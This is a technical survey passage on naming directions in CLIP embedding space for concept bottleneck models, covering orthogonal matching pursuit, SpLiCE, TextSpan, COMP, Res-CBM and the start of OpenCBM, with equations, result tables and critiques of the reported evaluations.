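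Suppose that $v$ is twice the embedding of "apple" plus the embedding of "red", and that these two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The bank also contains "apples", with a similarity of 0.9 to "apple" and 0.45 to "red". The dot products with $v$ are 2.5 for "apple", 2.25 for "apples" and 2 for "red", so the nearest-text rule puts "apples" second. Matching pursuit picks "apple" and subtracts 2.5 times its embedding. The remaining vector has a dot product of 0 with "apples" and 0.75 with "red", so matching pursuit picks "red" second.

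The coefficients are off, however. They are 2.5 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 1, because "apple" received credit for its overlap with "red". Subtracting "red" then leaves a vector that overlaps with "apple" again, and the procedure has to go back to it. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting all the coefficients after each pick. With the chosen texts as the columns of $T_S$,

$$\gamma = (T_S^\top T_S)^{-1} T_S^\top v, \qquad r = v - T_S\,\gamma$$

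In the example, the refit gives exactly 2 and 1, with no remainder. The choice of texts is still greedy and can miss the best combination, since finding the smallest set of texts that reproduces $v$ is an NP-hard problem. But the procedure takes little computation. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) points out that it needs only the dot products of the texts with each other and with $v$. A program can compute the dot products between texts once and reuse them for every new direction.

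After a refit, the residual is at right angles to every text chosen so far. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses this property by keeping the residual and discarding the chosen texts. It starts from the text embedding of a target concept, subtracts the part that can be built from a set of distracting texts, and takes the remainder as a purer direction for the target.

The same property would be useful in a concept bottleneck. If the base bank replaces the chosen texts, the residual is the part of $v$ that no weighted sum of the existing concepts can reproduce, and the next pick from the candidate bank names that part. This works only if the base bank is short enough to leave a residual, because a bank that spans the whole embedding space leaves none.

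All of this assumes that concepts combine by addition in CLIP space. Bhalla and colleagues tested the assumption by placing two pictures on one blank canvas and comparing the canvas's embedding with a weighted sum of the pictures' separate embeddings. The weights were nearly equal, at about 0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet photographs. The cosine similarity between the sum and the canvas's embedding was 0.76, so addition is a fair approximation but misses a good deal.

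### Orthogonal matching pursuit on images

Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023), in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, applied the procedure to CLIP's image embeddings and built a classifier on the result. They came to it from information pursuit, a method that works like the game of twenty questions and always asks the question whose answer is most informative. They proved that, for a suitable set of questions, information pursuit becomes orthogonal matching pursuit with one change. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that removes from a vector everything that the chosen texts explain. The next pick is then

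$$\arg\max_j\ \frac{|\Pi t_j \cdot r|}{\|\Pi t_j\|\,\|r\|}$$

The ordinary procedure uses only the numerator. Dividing by $\|\Pi t_j\|$ scores each text by the part of it that is still new, scaled to length one. This selects the text that reduces the error most after the refit.

In simulations with random vectors, the two versions recovered the correct items about equally often. Words are not random vectors, though, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention earlier reports that the normalised version does better when the items are strongly correlated. The division also carries a risk for naming, because a phrase may be chosen for a small part of its embedding that has little to do with its obvious meaning. A phrase with a similarity of 0.95 to one already chosen has only 31% of its length left, so the division multiplies its score by about 3.2.

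The classifier, CLIP-IP-OMP, takes its candidate bank from the concept lists that GPT-3 wrote for label-free CBM. It describes each image embedding with a fixed number of concepts from the bank and trains a linear layer to predict the classes from their coefficients. A concept's value therefore depends on which other concepts the procedure chose for that image, unlike in a label-free CBM. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of places, CLIP-IP-OMP was about as accurate as label-free CBM with far fewer concepts per explanation. The procedure doesn't use the class labels to choose concepts, so the chosen concepts may not separate the classes.

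In one example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a photograph of a tiger with nine concepts. Those with positive coefficients included "black and white striped fur", "prey animal" and "a Savannah", although the picture shows no savannah. "Salty flavor" and "witch" had negative coefficients, which they interpret as meaning that these things are absent from a tiger. Nearly everything else in the bank is also absent from a tiger, so it is hard to see what a reader learns from these two.

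### SpLiCE: only positive amounts

SpLiCE (2024) rules such terms out. For a centred image embedding $z$ and a matrix $C$ of centred vocabulary embeddings, Bhalla and colleagues solve

$$\min_{u \ge 0}\ \|Cu - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i u_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. With $\lambda$ between about 0.2 and 0.3, an image typically gets 5 to 20 words. Unlike matching pursuit, this method finds all the weights together. A near-synonym of a word already in use usually gets little or no weight, because it hardly reduces the error but adds as much penalty per unit of weight as any other word.

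The constraint $u \ge 0$ makes centring essential, because nonnegative combinations of uncentred text embeddings stay inside the text cone, and the image embeddings lie outside it.

Bhalla and colleagues justify using only non-negative weights by noting that "tiger", unlike "day", has no opposite, so a negative amount of it has no clear meaning. They also found that the embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite directions would give −1. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding even less, with a similarity to the original word of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. A negative weight on "day" therefore doesn't represent "night", and the vocabulary has to contain both words. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly but made the words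 match human captions less well.

Bhalla and colleagues took the vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a large public set of images with text. They dropped near-duplicates (similarity above 0.9) and two-word phrases whose embedding is close to the average of the two words' embeddings, then kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. Replacing this vocabulary with GPT-3's concept lists made both accuracy and reconstruction clearly worse.

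To measure what the words preserve, Bhalla and colleagues matched the reconstructed embeddings to class names without any training. With 20 to 35 words per image, the results on four datasets were:

| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | SpLiCE, 20–35 words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

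With 512 words, accuracy equalled or slightly exceeded CLIP's on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a third dataset. The embedding also has 512 dimensions, so using that many words didn't compress it. With fewer words, accuracy on ImageNet suffered from gaps in the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species that common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names.

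The resulting words are mostly nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can include the meaning of an adjective, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit". This is efficient for reconstruction but makes missing attributes harder to identify, since a direction for yellowness might be described by the name of a yellow object. Some words also name things associated with the images rather than things in them. For example, "doll" was among the top seven words for ImageNet's kimono class, although every photograph in that class shows a real person.

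### TextSpan: words for what varies

SpLiCE and CLIP-IP-OMP each describe one image at a time. A direction that a classifier lacks matters across many images, and TextSpan works at that scale. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) developed it in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to find out what the parts of CLIP's image encoder do. The encoder cuts an image into patches and processes them in a stack of layers, where units called attention heads gather information from the patches. The heads in the last four layers account for most of the layers' direct influence on the final embedding. Because the embedding is a sum of contributions, each head's contribution is a vector in CLIP space.

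For one head, let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be its contributions for $K$ images and $\bar{c}$ their mean. TextSpan looks for a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $m$ descriptions that explains as much of the variance as possible:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar{c}) \big\|^2$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some weighted sum of the chosen texts can reproduce. The search is again greedy:

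1. Take the dot product of every candidate text with every $c_k$, and pick the text whose values vary most from image to image.
2. Subtract the direction of that text from all the $c_k$.
3. Subtract it from all the remaining candidate texts as well, and return to step 1.

A phrase that scores equally high on every image has no variance, so this rule needs no separate correction for generic texts or the modality gap. The subtraction in step 3 makes TextSpan unlikely to choose near-synonyms. Once it has chosen "An image with dogs", the subtraction leaves only a short vector for a phrase like "A photo of a dog", so that phrase's scores can't vary much across images.

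The candidate descriptions were 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT. After a first batch, Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the patterns in the results and asked for more sentences of the same kinds, such as those about colours and letters. Many heads specialised. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and those for another were "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3". Other heads had no clear theme. The descriptions for one were "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the candidates may lack the right description, or that the head may make sense only together with others.

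They then replaced the contribution of each late head with its projection onto 60 descriptions and everything else with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the unmodified model. However, Gentile and colleagues count only 64 output directions per head in the same model, so 60 texts cover nearly all of them, whatever the texts mean. The comparison between candidate pools is better evidence for the descriptions, because ChatGPT's sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

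The descriptions also helped edit the model. Gandelsman and colleagues disabled the heads whose descriptions referred to locations, then tested the model on a dataset that places waterbirds and landbirds on misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Disabling ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by their descriptions accounts for perhaps 15 of the 25 points. The same edit raised the largest model's accuracy on its worst-affected group by only six points.

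### Keeping the words coherent

A single head can respond to several things, and TextSpan gives all of them in one list. Gentile and colleagues first split the head into parts, which requires no images. They apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix that determines what the head writes into the embedding. This gives pairs of directions, and the head reads along one direction in each pair and writes along the other. They then centre the written directions and the texts, as SpLiCE does, and look for words to describe each written direction.

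Orthogonal matching pursuit with non-negative weights reconstructed these directions well, but the words often had little to do with each other, even when there were only five. This follows from how the procedure works. Each pick removes everything similar to itself, so the next one tends to come from somewhere else. The nearest-text rule has the opposite problem, with words that agree but cover only a narrow part of the direction. Coherent orthogonal matching pursuit (COMP) is a compromise. It scores a candidate $t_i$ by its fit to the residual plus its average similarity to the set $S$ of texts already chosen:

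$$\mathrm{score}(t_i) = r \cdot t_i + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} t_i \cdot t_j$$

With $\lambda = 0$, COMP is ordinary matching pursuit. At $\lambda = 0.3$, it described one direction as "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". None of these is the right name, but a reader can easily see that they share the number two. COMP described another direction as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two more phrases about red. The method is designed to bring back some of the near-synonyms that matching pursuit removes.

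Gentile and colleagues report that COMP's reconstructions stay close to those of the ordinary procedure while its word sets are much more coherent. A language model rated coherence by judging how well the words in a set belong together. The added term rewards almost the same thing, so the higher ratings are unsurprising and don't show that the words fit the direction better. In a more informative second test, a vision-language model compared the words with the images closest to each direction and gave consistently high scores.

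They took their candidates from ConceptNet, and this bank of 1.35 million entries gave better reconstructions than SpLiCE's vocabulary or TextSpan's sentences with every procedure they tried. Part of the gain probably comes from size alone, but a larger bank also makes finer distinctions. Pruning near-duplicates, as SpLiCE does, can remove the difference between "cherry red" and "scarlet red", which may be what a classifier is missing.

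COMP does not resolve the sign of a direction. A singular value decomposition determines each pair of directions only up to a common change of sign, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid results, and a head can push the embedding either way. Because COMP uses non-negative weights, it describes only the end that the software returns. Antonyms are not opposite directions in CLIP space, so we can't infer the words for one end from the words for the other. A direction that separates two classes, such as computers and televisions, also has two ends, and naming it properly requires running the search on both $v$ and $-v$.

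## 2024: learning the missing directions, then naming them

TextSpan and COMP name directions that a network already contains. When a concept list is incomplete, a method must first find the missing directions, and the obvious place to look is among the errors a model makes with the current list. Res-CBM (Shang et al., 2024) does this in two stages. It first trains a few unnamed vectors to correct the concept layer's errors. It then replaces them, one at a time, with vectors that it also trains to move closer to words.

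### Purity, precision and completeness

Shang and colleagues judge a concept list by its purity, precision and completeness. Purity means that each concept is simple. "Small, black insect with six legs" fails because "small", "black", "insect" and "leg" could replace it and would also apply to other classes. Precision means that both people and CLIP can recognise the concept, and that it is not much harder to recognise than the classes themselves. They give "amphibians" and "perennial" as examples that fail this test. They judge completeness by how close a model's accuracy comes to that of a linear probe.

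The argument for purity is that a few simple words combine into a great many descriptions. In Shang and colleagues' geometric picture, "black animal with fur" adds nothing to a space that "black" and "furry" already span. But CLIP embeddings add up only approximately, so the phrase's embedding need not lie in the plane of the two words. Splitting a phrase into its parts can also lose information that a linear layer needs. In an artificial example, one class consists of black bears and white air conditioners, and the other of polar bears and black computers. No weighted sum of yes-or-no scores for "black" and "furry" separates these classes, but adding a third score for things that are both black and furry makes it possible.

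Precision is harder to check. If CLIP represents "Helarctos", the genus of the sun bear, poorly, the word's text embedding may not align well with the embeddings of sun bear photographs, and the class layer will receive misleading scores. Measuring this for every word would require labelled images, which CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary. Shang and colleagues instead rely on choosing the source of their words carefully.

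Precision and completeness can also conflict. A list that separates 200 species of bird probably needs ornithologists' terms, which are the ones CLIP represents least well and most readers know least well.

### Two banks

The candidate bank consists of the nouns and adjectives in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs for which crowd workers recorded the objects, their attributes and the relations between them as a graph. Each node is a single object or attribute, so most of the terms are simple. Shang and colleagues argue that words from CLIP's own training data would be the safest choice for precision, and they consider these graphs a suitable basis. People wrote the terms to describe photographs, so most of them should name something visible, though that doesn't guarantee that CLIP places each term correctly.

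The base bank has two sources. One is a general library of concepts from earlier work on concept vectors. The other is ConceptNet, where Shang and colleagues follow the same five relations from each class name as the post-hoc CBM. Calling the general library $G$, the ConceptNet neighbours $N$ and the candidate bank $\mathcal{E}^*$, the base bank is

$$\mathcal{E}_0 = (G \cap \mathcal{E}^*) \cup (N \cap \mathcal{E}^*)$$

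A term therefore enters the bank only if it also occurs in Visual Genome. For CIFAR-100, this removes at least 68 of ConceptNet's 440 neighbours, since the base bank has only 372 terms from both sources together.

The formula also makes every base concept a candidate, so the second stage can choose a word that the base bank already has, although a duplicate would hardly reduce the classification error.

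### Stage one: vectors without names

The first stage adds $D$ vectors with random starting values, the rows of $U$, to the concept model. As before, $A$ holds the class weights of the named concepts and $B$ those of the residual vectors. Each batch of training images goes through the model twice. The first pass updates only $A$ and leaves the residual vectors out:

$$\min_{A}\ \operatorname*{mean}_n\ \mathcal{L}\big(AWf_n,\ y_n\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(A)$$

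The second pass freezes $A$ and updates $U$ and $B$:

$$\min_{B,\,U}\ \operatorname*{mean}_n\ \mathcal{L}\big(AWf_n + BUf_n,\ y_n\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(B)$$

$\Omega$ is a penalty on the weights. In practice the scores are cosine similarities, so a long residual vector cannot produce extreme values.

Training everything in one pass would make it hard to separate known concepts from missing ones. Suppose the class "polar bear" needs a weight of 2 on "furry". A residual vector could move towards the embedding of "furry" and take half of that weight. A squared penalty would favor this split, because the penalty is 4 for one weight of 2 but only 2 for two weights of 1. "Furry" would then look less important than it is, and a search for the residual vector's name would return "furry", which is already on the list.

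With two passes, the named concepts first explain as much as they can without help. A short calculation shows what this leaves for the residual vectors. Let $p_n$ be the predicted class probabilities for image $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If $A$ has reached its optimum without a penalty, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the scores of every base concept $w_i$. While the residual vectors still contribute nothing to the predictions, the gradient that moves them therefore has no component along $w_i$:

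$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial U}\,w_i \;\propto\; B^\top \sum_n (p_n - y_n)\,(f_n \cdot w_i) = 0$$

So the errors do not push the residual vectors towards known concepts. The vectors can still overlap with those concepts, because they start from random values with components in every direction, the penalty keeps $A$ short of its optimum, and $A$ is still changing in the early batches. No term in the loss requires the residual vectors to be orthogonal to the base bank.

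Shang and colleagues used 20 or 30 residual vectors for most datasets, but 10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. A small number limits what the vectors can express, because the product $BU$ can combine only $D$ directions. The limit has no effect for CIFAR-10, since ten vectors for ten classes can reproduce any linear layer on the embedding, including the unnamed layer of PCBM-h. With 15 vectors for 100 classes, or 30 for 200 bird species, the classes have to share directions, and a shared direction is more likely to correspond to something that has a name.

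Sharing alone does not make a vector readable. In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) trained extra vectors in a similar bottleneck for birds and used a small language model to translate each one into a phrase. When they trained the vectors on the classification loss alone, GPT-4o rated only 0.05% of the phrases as fitting the images, compared with about 48% of the phrases GPT-3.5 had written about the same species.

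### Stage two: one vector at a time

The second stage of Res-CBM works through the residual vectors in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Delete one residual vector and its class weights.
2. Add a new vector $v$ to the base bank. It starts at the mean of the base bank's text embeddings, plus some noise.
3. Set the weight of $v$ for each class to the cosine similarity between $v$ and the embedding of the class name.
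4. Train in two passes per batch again. The first pass updates $v$, its class weights $a$ and the matrix $A$. The second pass freezes these and updates the residual vectors that remain.

The first pass minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_n\ \mathcal{L}\big(AWf_n + a\,(v \cdot f_n),\ y_n\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}(v) + \lambda\,\Omega(A, a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of a new term, the concept similarity loss. With $T_M(v)$ for the $M$ candidates most similar to $v$, and $t_j$ for their text embeddings,

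$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j \in T_M(v)} \cos(v, t_j)$$

The classification loss moves $v$ to where it corrects errors, and the similarity loss keeps it close to words. After the round, $v$ counts as a base concept, and the process repeats until no residual vectors are left.

The similarity loss also deals with the sign of a direction, which COMP left open. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ need not affect accuracy, because the class weights can change sign too. Only one of the two is likely to lie near word embeddings, and the loss favours that one.

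Starting $v$ at the mean of the base bank places it in the region where text embeddings lie, which speeds up training. Shang and colleagues avoided the mean of the candidate bank because $v$ might then start too close to one candidate and settle there immediately. The initial class weights are meant to keep training stable. A vector near the mean is probably about equally similar to all class names, so its weights start out nearly equal. Nearly equal weights add almost the same amount to every class total, so the new vector has little effect on predictions at first.

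Oddly, in these formulas the new vector does not start from the residual vector it replaces, and its training loss does not contain the other residual vectors. They change only in the second pass, and nothing in the first pass depends on them. The same is true of $A$ in stage one. A program that followed the published equations but never trained $U$ should therefore find the same named vectors, apart from random variation. On this reading, the residual vectors show how much accuracy is missing and how many words it might take to recover it, but they do not influence which words the method finds.

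However, Shang and colleagues explain their small value of $\alpha$ by saying that the classification loss is already low once the residual vectors have filled the gap. This makes sense only if the loss for $v$ includes those vectors, in which case $v$ would learn what the other vectors leave unexplained. The explanation is therefore inconsistent with the equations. Liu and colleagues, who compared their own model with Res-CBM, call the effectiveness of Res-CBM's residual structure an open question.

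Either way, the choice of a word depends on the errors that the current list leaves, unlike in label-free CBM, LaBo or V2C-CBM.

### Five candidates and a weight of 0.1

Shang and colleagues set $M$ to 5 and $\alpha$ to 0.1 after varying each separately, and the results at the extremes help explain the method.

When $M$ is very small, the vector converges to a single word and stays there. With $M = 1$, the similarity loss is zero at the embedding of every word in the bank, so the vector settles on the nearest word even if another would correct more errors. When $M$ is large, the vector swings between different concepts, and both accuracy and similarity fall. The top candidates then include words with little in common, and they change as the vector moves, so the similarity loss keeps pulling it in different directions.

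The weight $\alpha$ has a similar trade-off. If it is large, the vector satisfies the similarity loss and stops moving toward a more useful concept. If it is small, the vector ends up far from every word, so picking the nearest word is much like picking one at random, and accuracy falls too.

With $M = 5$, the similarity loss does not lead to a word at all. Its gradient pulls $v$ towards the average of the five nearest candidates. Suppose that these are near-synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to each other. If $v$ lies exactly on one of them, its similarities are 1 and four times 0.7, which average 0.76. If it lies in the middle of the group, its similarity to each word is

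$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.7}{5}} \approx 0.87$$

The middle therefore has the lower loss, 0.13 compared with 0.24. The difference, multiplied by 0.1, is only about 0.01, so a modest improvement in classification can outweigh it. Shang and colleagues expect the classification loss to determine which of the five concepts the vector converges to. The classification loss may well favour one side of the group, but neither loss pushes the vector to stop exactly at a word.

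The similarity values need some caution because the formula uses uncentred text embeddings, which all share a common component. A vector near the mean of the base bank already has that component, so it can score fairly high without being close to any word in meaning.

### Is "nectar" a word or a vector?

Shang and colleagues write that their method converts the learned vectors into concepts from the candidate bank. They do not specify whether the finished model keeps $v$ and displays the nearest word as its label, or replaces $v$ with the text embedding of that word. The difference matters if $v$ ends up between words.

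The experiment with $\alpha$ hints that Shang and colleagues replaced each learned vector with its nearest word before measuring accuracy. A vector that can move freely should classify the training images at least as well as one that must stay near words, yet loosening the constraint lowered Res-CBM's accuracy. Replacing the vectors would explain the drop, since a distant word is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues' HybridCBM, which keeps its learned vectors, behaved roughly as expected. In one comparison, its accuracy was 84.60% with the classification loss alone and 84.54% with all the extra constraints. Trouble in training could also have lowered Res-CBM's accuracy, so the hint is not proof. The Res-CBM code is public on GitHub under the account HelloSCM, and it is worth checking whether it makes this replacement before relying on the names.

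The difference is large enough to affect how a person can use the model. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to "nectar" still has about half its length at right angles to that word:

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} \approx 0.49$$

If the model keeps the vector, the score labelled "nectar" is not CLIP's score for "nectar". Some of the classifier's improvement may come from the part the label does not describe, which is leakage. A person who corrects the "nectar" score would also unknowingly change this unnamed part.

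If the program replaces the learned vector with the word's CLIP embedding, the score is exactly what CLIP computes for the word. The name is then as reliable as any other in the bank, and a person can check it the same way, by looking at the highest-scoring images. But the class weights were trained for the old vector and need retraining, and the accuracy is meaningful only if it is measured after the swap.

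### Accuracy on CIFAR

Shang and colleagues compared Res-CBM with earlier models on the same CLIP encoder, a version called RN50. They gave LaBo an ordinary class layer so that only the concepts differed. LaBo's row shows its best result on each dataset:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Concepts | CIFAR-100 | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, direct ConceptNet neighbours | 80.44% | 175 | 53.79% | 440 |
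| Label-free CBM | 86.77% | 143 | 67.45% | 892 |
| LaBo | 87.52% | 300 | 67.36% | 2,000 |
| PCBM-h | 87.57% | 175, plus unnamed layer | 66.83% | 440, plus unnamed layer |
| Res-CBM | 88.03% | 237 + 10 | 67.91% | 372 + 15 |
| Linear probe | 88.58% | none | 69.95% | none |

Res-CBM reaches a completeness ratio of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.90 and 0.77 for the post-hoc CBM. Label-free CBM and LaBo come within about half a point of Res-CBM on CIFAR-100, but they use more than twice and five times as many concepts, respectively. On both datasets, Res-CBM uses far fewer concepts than the embedding's 1,024 dimensions, so the class layer cannot simply reconstruct the image embedding from the concept scores.

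Shang and colleagues emphasise that Res-CBM beats even PCBM-h, but on CIFAR-100 this depends on their own run of PCBM-h. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 69.1% for PCBM-h, which is higher than Res-CBM's result, though they used a somewhat longer concept list. Res-CBM reached only 65.7% when Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran it for *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. Differences of a point or two between these models are therefore not very informative.

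The table also doesn't separate the effect of the new words from that of the base bank. Res-CBM starts with a different bank from the post-hoc CBM, and Shang and colleagues don't report accuracy on CIFAR for Res-CBM's starting bank alone.

### Before and after

They do give it for six other datasets. Five are subsets of LAD, a collection of photographs with labelled attributes, and the sixth is CUB, the set of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. On each dataset, the method added up to 30 concepts to a base bank of between 162 and 242:

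| Dataset | Base bank only | With discovered concepts | CBM trained on labelled attributes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% |

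The mean rose from 58.12% to 70.09%, compared with 66.89% for the supervised CBM. (The six figures for the base bank average 58.21%, so the printed 58.12% is probably a slip.) The largest gains were 24 points on hairstyles and 23 on fruit, where the base bank did worst. These are the strongest results in the paper, because only the discovered concepts changed in the model.

The supervised CBM is a weaker baseline than its name suggests. Shang and colleagues trained it on frozen CLIP features, and it reached 65.1% on the bird photographs. In 2020, Koh and colleagues had reached about 80% by training a whole network to predict the attributes. A post-hoc CBM that used the text embeddings of the labelled attributes did about as well as the supervised one, with a mean of 66.31%. Shang and colleagues conclude that the choice of concepts matters more than the structure of the model. Their comparison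 supports this for models that use the same frozen features.

Almost any new word raises accuracy somewhat, so a control with 30 other words from the candidate bank would have shown how much of the improvement comes from finding the right ones. The closest experiment to this used a very small $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10, where the choice of words became almost random and accuracy was lower.

The improvement on birds was the smallest, at 2.6 points, although the probe shows that CLIP's embedding contains much more information. The few-shot experiments, which used a larger version of CLIP, showed a similar pattern. On fine-grained datasets, unlike on common objects, Res-CBM beat the probe only with the smallest training sets. The probe overtook it with more training data, especially on flowers and birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot express the subtle differences between such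 classes.

Res-CBM can also extend another method's concept list. When Shang and colleagues added residual vectors to label-free CBM on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily before levelling off at around 15 vectors. For ten classes, ten unrestricted vectors can already represent every possible linear layer, so any gain beyond ten must come either from easier training or from the model needing more vectors because those tied to words are less flexible.

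### "Nectar" and "rough"

Shang and colleagues explain two of the discovered concepts. In the animal photographs, a model with only the base bank confused some honeybees and dragonflies because the same concepts scored highly for both. The model classified these images correctly after the method added "nectar", which honeybees gather from flowers and dragonflies do not. In the fruit photographs, the added concept "rough" separated hawthorns from peaches, which Shang and colleagues describe as smoother.

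Both words make sense to a reader who already knows the classes, which is a reason for caution. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph of a bee, so a direction near "nectar" could be responding to the flower under the bee, and "flower" or "blossom" might be a better name. A few photographs could test this. If the direction responds to flowers, a dragonfly on a blossom will get a high score and move towards "honeybee", but a honeybee at the entrance to its hive will not.

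"Rough" has a different problem, ambiguity, which is a side effect of purity. On its own, the word could describe bark, cloth, a sketch or the sea. A phrase such as "rough skin" would be less ambiguous, but the bank contains only single nouns and adjectives.

Shang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method. They do not report how many mistakes each word corrected or caused. They also did not ask people whether the names fitted the highest-scoring images, as Oikarinen and colleagues had done for label-free CBM.

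### Concept utilisation efficiency

A short list of simple words is easier to read than thousands of phrases, and accuracy alone does not reflect this. Shang and colleagues therefore introduced concept utilisation efficiency (CUE), which divides accuracy by the total length of the list:

$$\mathrm{CUE} = \frac{10{,}000 \times \mathrm{accuracy}}{N \times \bar{L}}$$

$N$ is the number of concepts and $\bar{L}$ the average number of letters in each. Res-CBM has 247 concepts for CIFAR-10, with an average of 7 letters, so its CUE is

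$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.8803}{247 \times 7} = 5.091$$

The label-free CBM scores 5.057, and LaBo, with 300 phrases averaging 26 letters, scores 1.122. The post-hoc CBM with direct ConceptNet neighbours scores 5.107, slightly more than Res-CBM, because its shorter list offsets an accuracy that is 7.6 points lower. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scores 2.54, compared with 1.36 for the post-hoc CBM.

Shang and colleagues count letters to discourage compound and obscure terms. If only the number of concepts mattered, "green leaf" would be penalized less than "green" and "leaf" separately. Common words also tend to be short, so "dog" is penalized less than "canidae". This reasoning is plausible, but the choice of unit affects the ranking. When they count words instead, Res-CBM moves ahead of the post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-10, at 3.507 to 3.482.

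A bigger problem is that CUE rewards short lists almost without limit. Take a model for CIFAR-10 whose only concept is "dog" and whose accuracy is no better than chance, at 10%. Its CUE is 1,000 divided by 3, or about 333, which is 65 times that of Res-CBM. Shang and colleagues avoid the worst of this by plotting CUE against accuracy and looking for models that do well on both. Zhao and colleagues object that CUE has no clear upper bound and depends on how people format the text. Their alternative ignores spelling and takes the logarithm of the number of concepts:

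$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{accuracy}}{(\log_k N)^{0.25}}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the classes, which is 4 for CIFAR-10. Using Shang and colleagues' figures, Res-CBM scores 0.62 and the post-hoc CBM 0.58. These scores agree better with how useful the two models are, although the exponent of 0.25 is a choice and a larger one would favour shorter lists again. Neither measure accounts for whether the names are right.

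### Rare words and repeated training

One limit that Shang and colleagues mention is that it remains hard to build a candidate bank for fine-grained datasets. Visual Genome describes everyday scenes, and its nouns and adjectives offer few ways to describe the difference between two species of warbler. They suggest making a specialised bank for each such task, which would bring back some of the expert work that CLIP had removed. Liu and colleagues make the more general criticism that Res-CBM cannot learn a concept outside its bank.

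The consequences may be worse for the names than for accuracy. If the bank has no word for what a classifier is missing, the similarity loss still pulls the vector towards the five nearest words, and the method returns one of them. A low similarity between the final vector and its nearest word could serve as a warning. Shang and colleagues recorded this similarity in their experiments on $M$ and $\alpha$ but did not use it to reject names.

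The second limit is computing time. The method finds one concept per round, so thirty new concepts take thirty rounds in sequence. Each round trains the class layer, the new vector and all the remaining residual vectors, and compares the new vector with the whole candidate bank throughout. Shang and colleagues hope to find several concepts in parallel, but this is not simple, because two vectors trained at the same time on the same errors could easily arrive at the same word. Working in sequence avoids that, but it makes the result depend on the order. Each round works on the errors left by earlier words, so a poor first choice affects all the later ones.

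## 2024: naming what is left of a classifier's weights

Res-CBM trains again for every word it adds, whereas OpenCBM finishes training before it looks for words that explain the classifier. Tan and colleagues presented OpenCBM at the European Conference on Computer Vision in October 2024. They wanted people to be able to change a model's concept list after training, for example to test whether a bird classifier relies on the sky or trees in the background. OpenCBM rebuilds each class's weights from the words a person supplies, and it can search a larger vocabulary for words that describe what the supplied ones fail to explain.

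### Pulling an image network towards CLIP

Tan and colleagues train their own image network, because CLIP's encoder may miss details that matter for the task. A linear layer at the end gives the network's output $f$ as many entries as a CLIP embedding. To make $f$ comparable with text, they average the CLIP embeddings of each class's training images into a prototype $P_k$ and train the network on two losses at once:

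$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} - \beta_2\cos(P_y, f)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class $y$. The best results came from $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 5$.

The method pulls each image towards a prototype rather than its own CLIP embedding, because CLIP places some photographs among the wrong species. On the CUB bird photographs, with both loss weights set to 1, accuracy was 81.8% with the prototypes and 79.8% with the individual embeddings.

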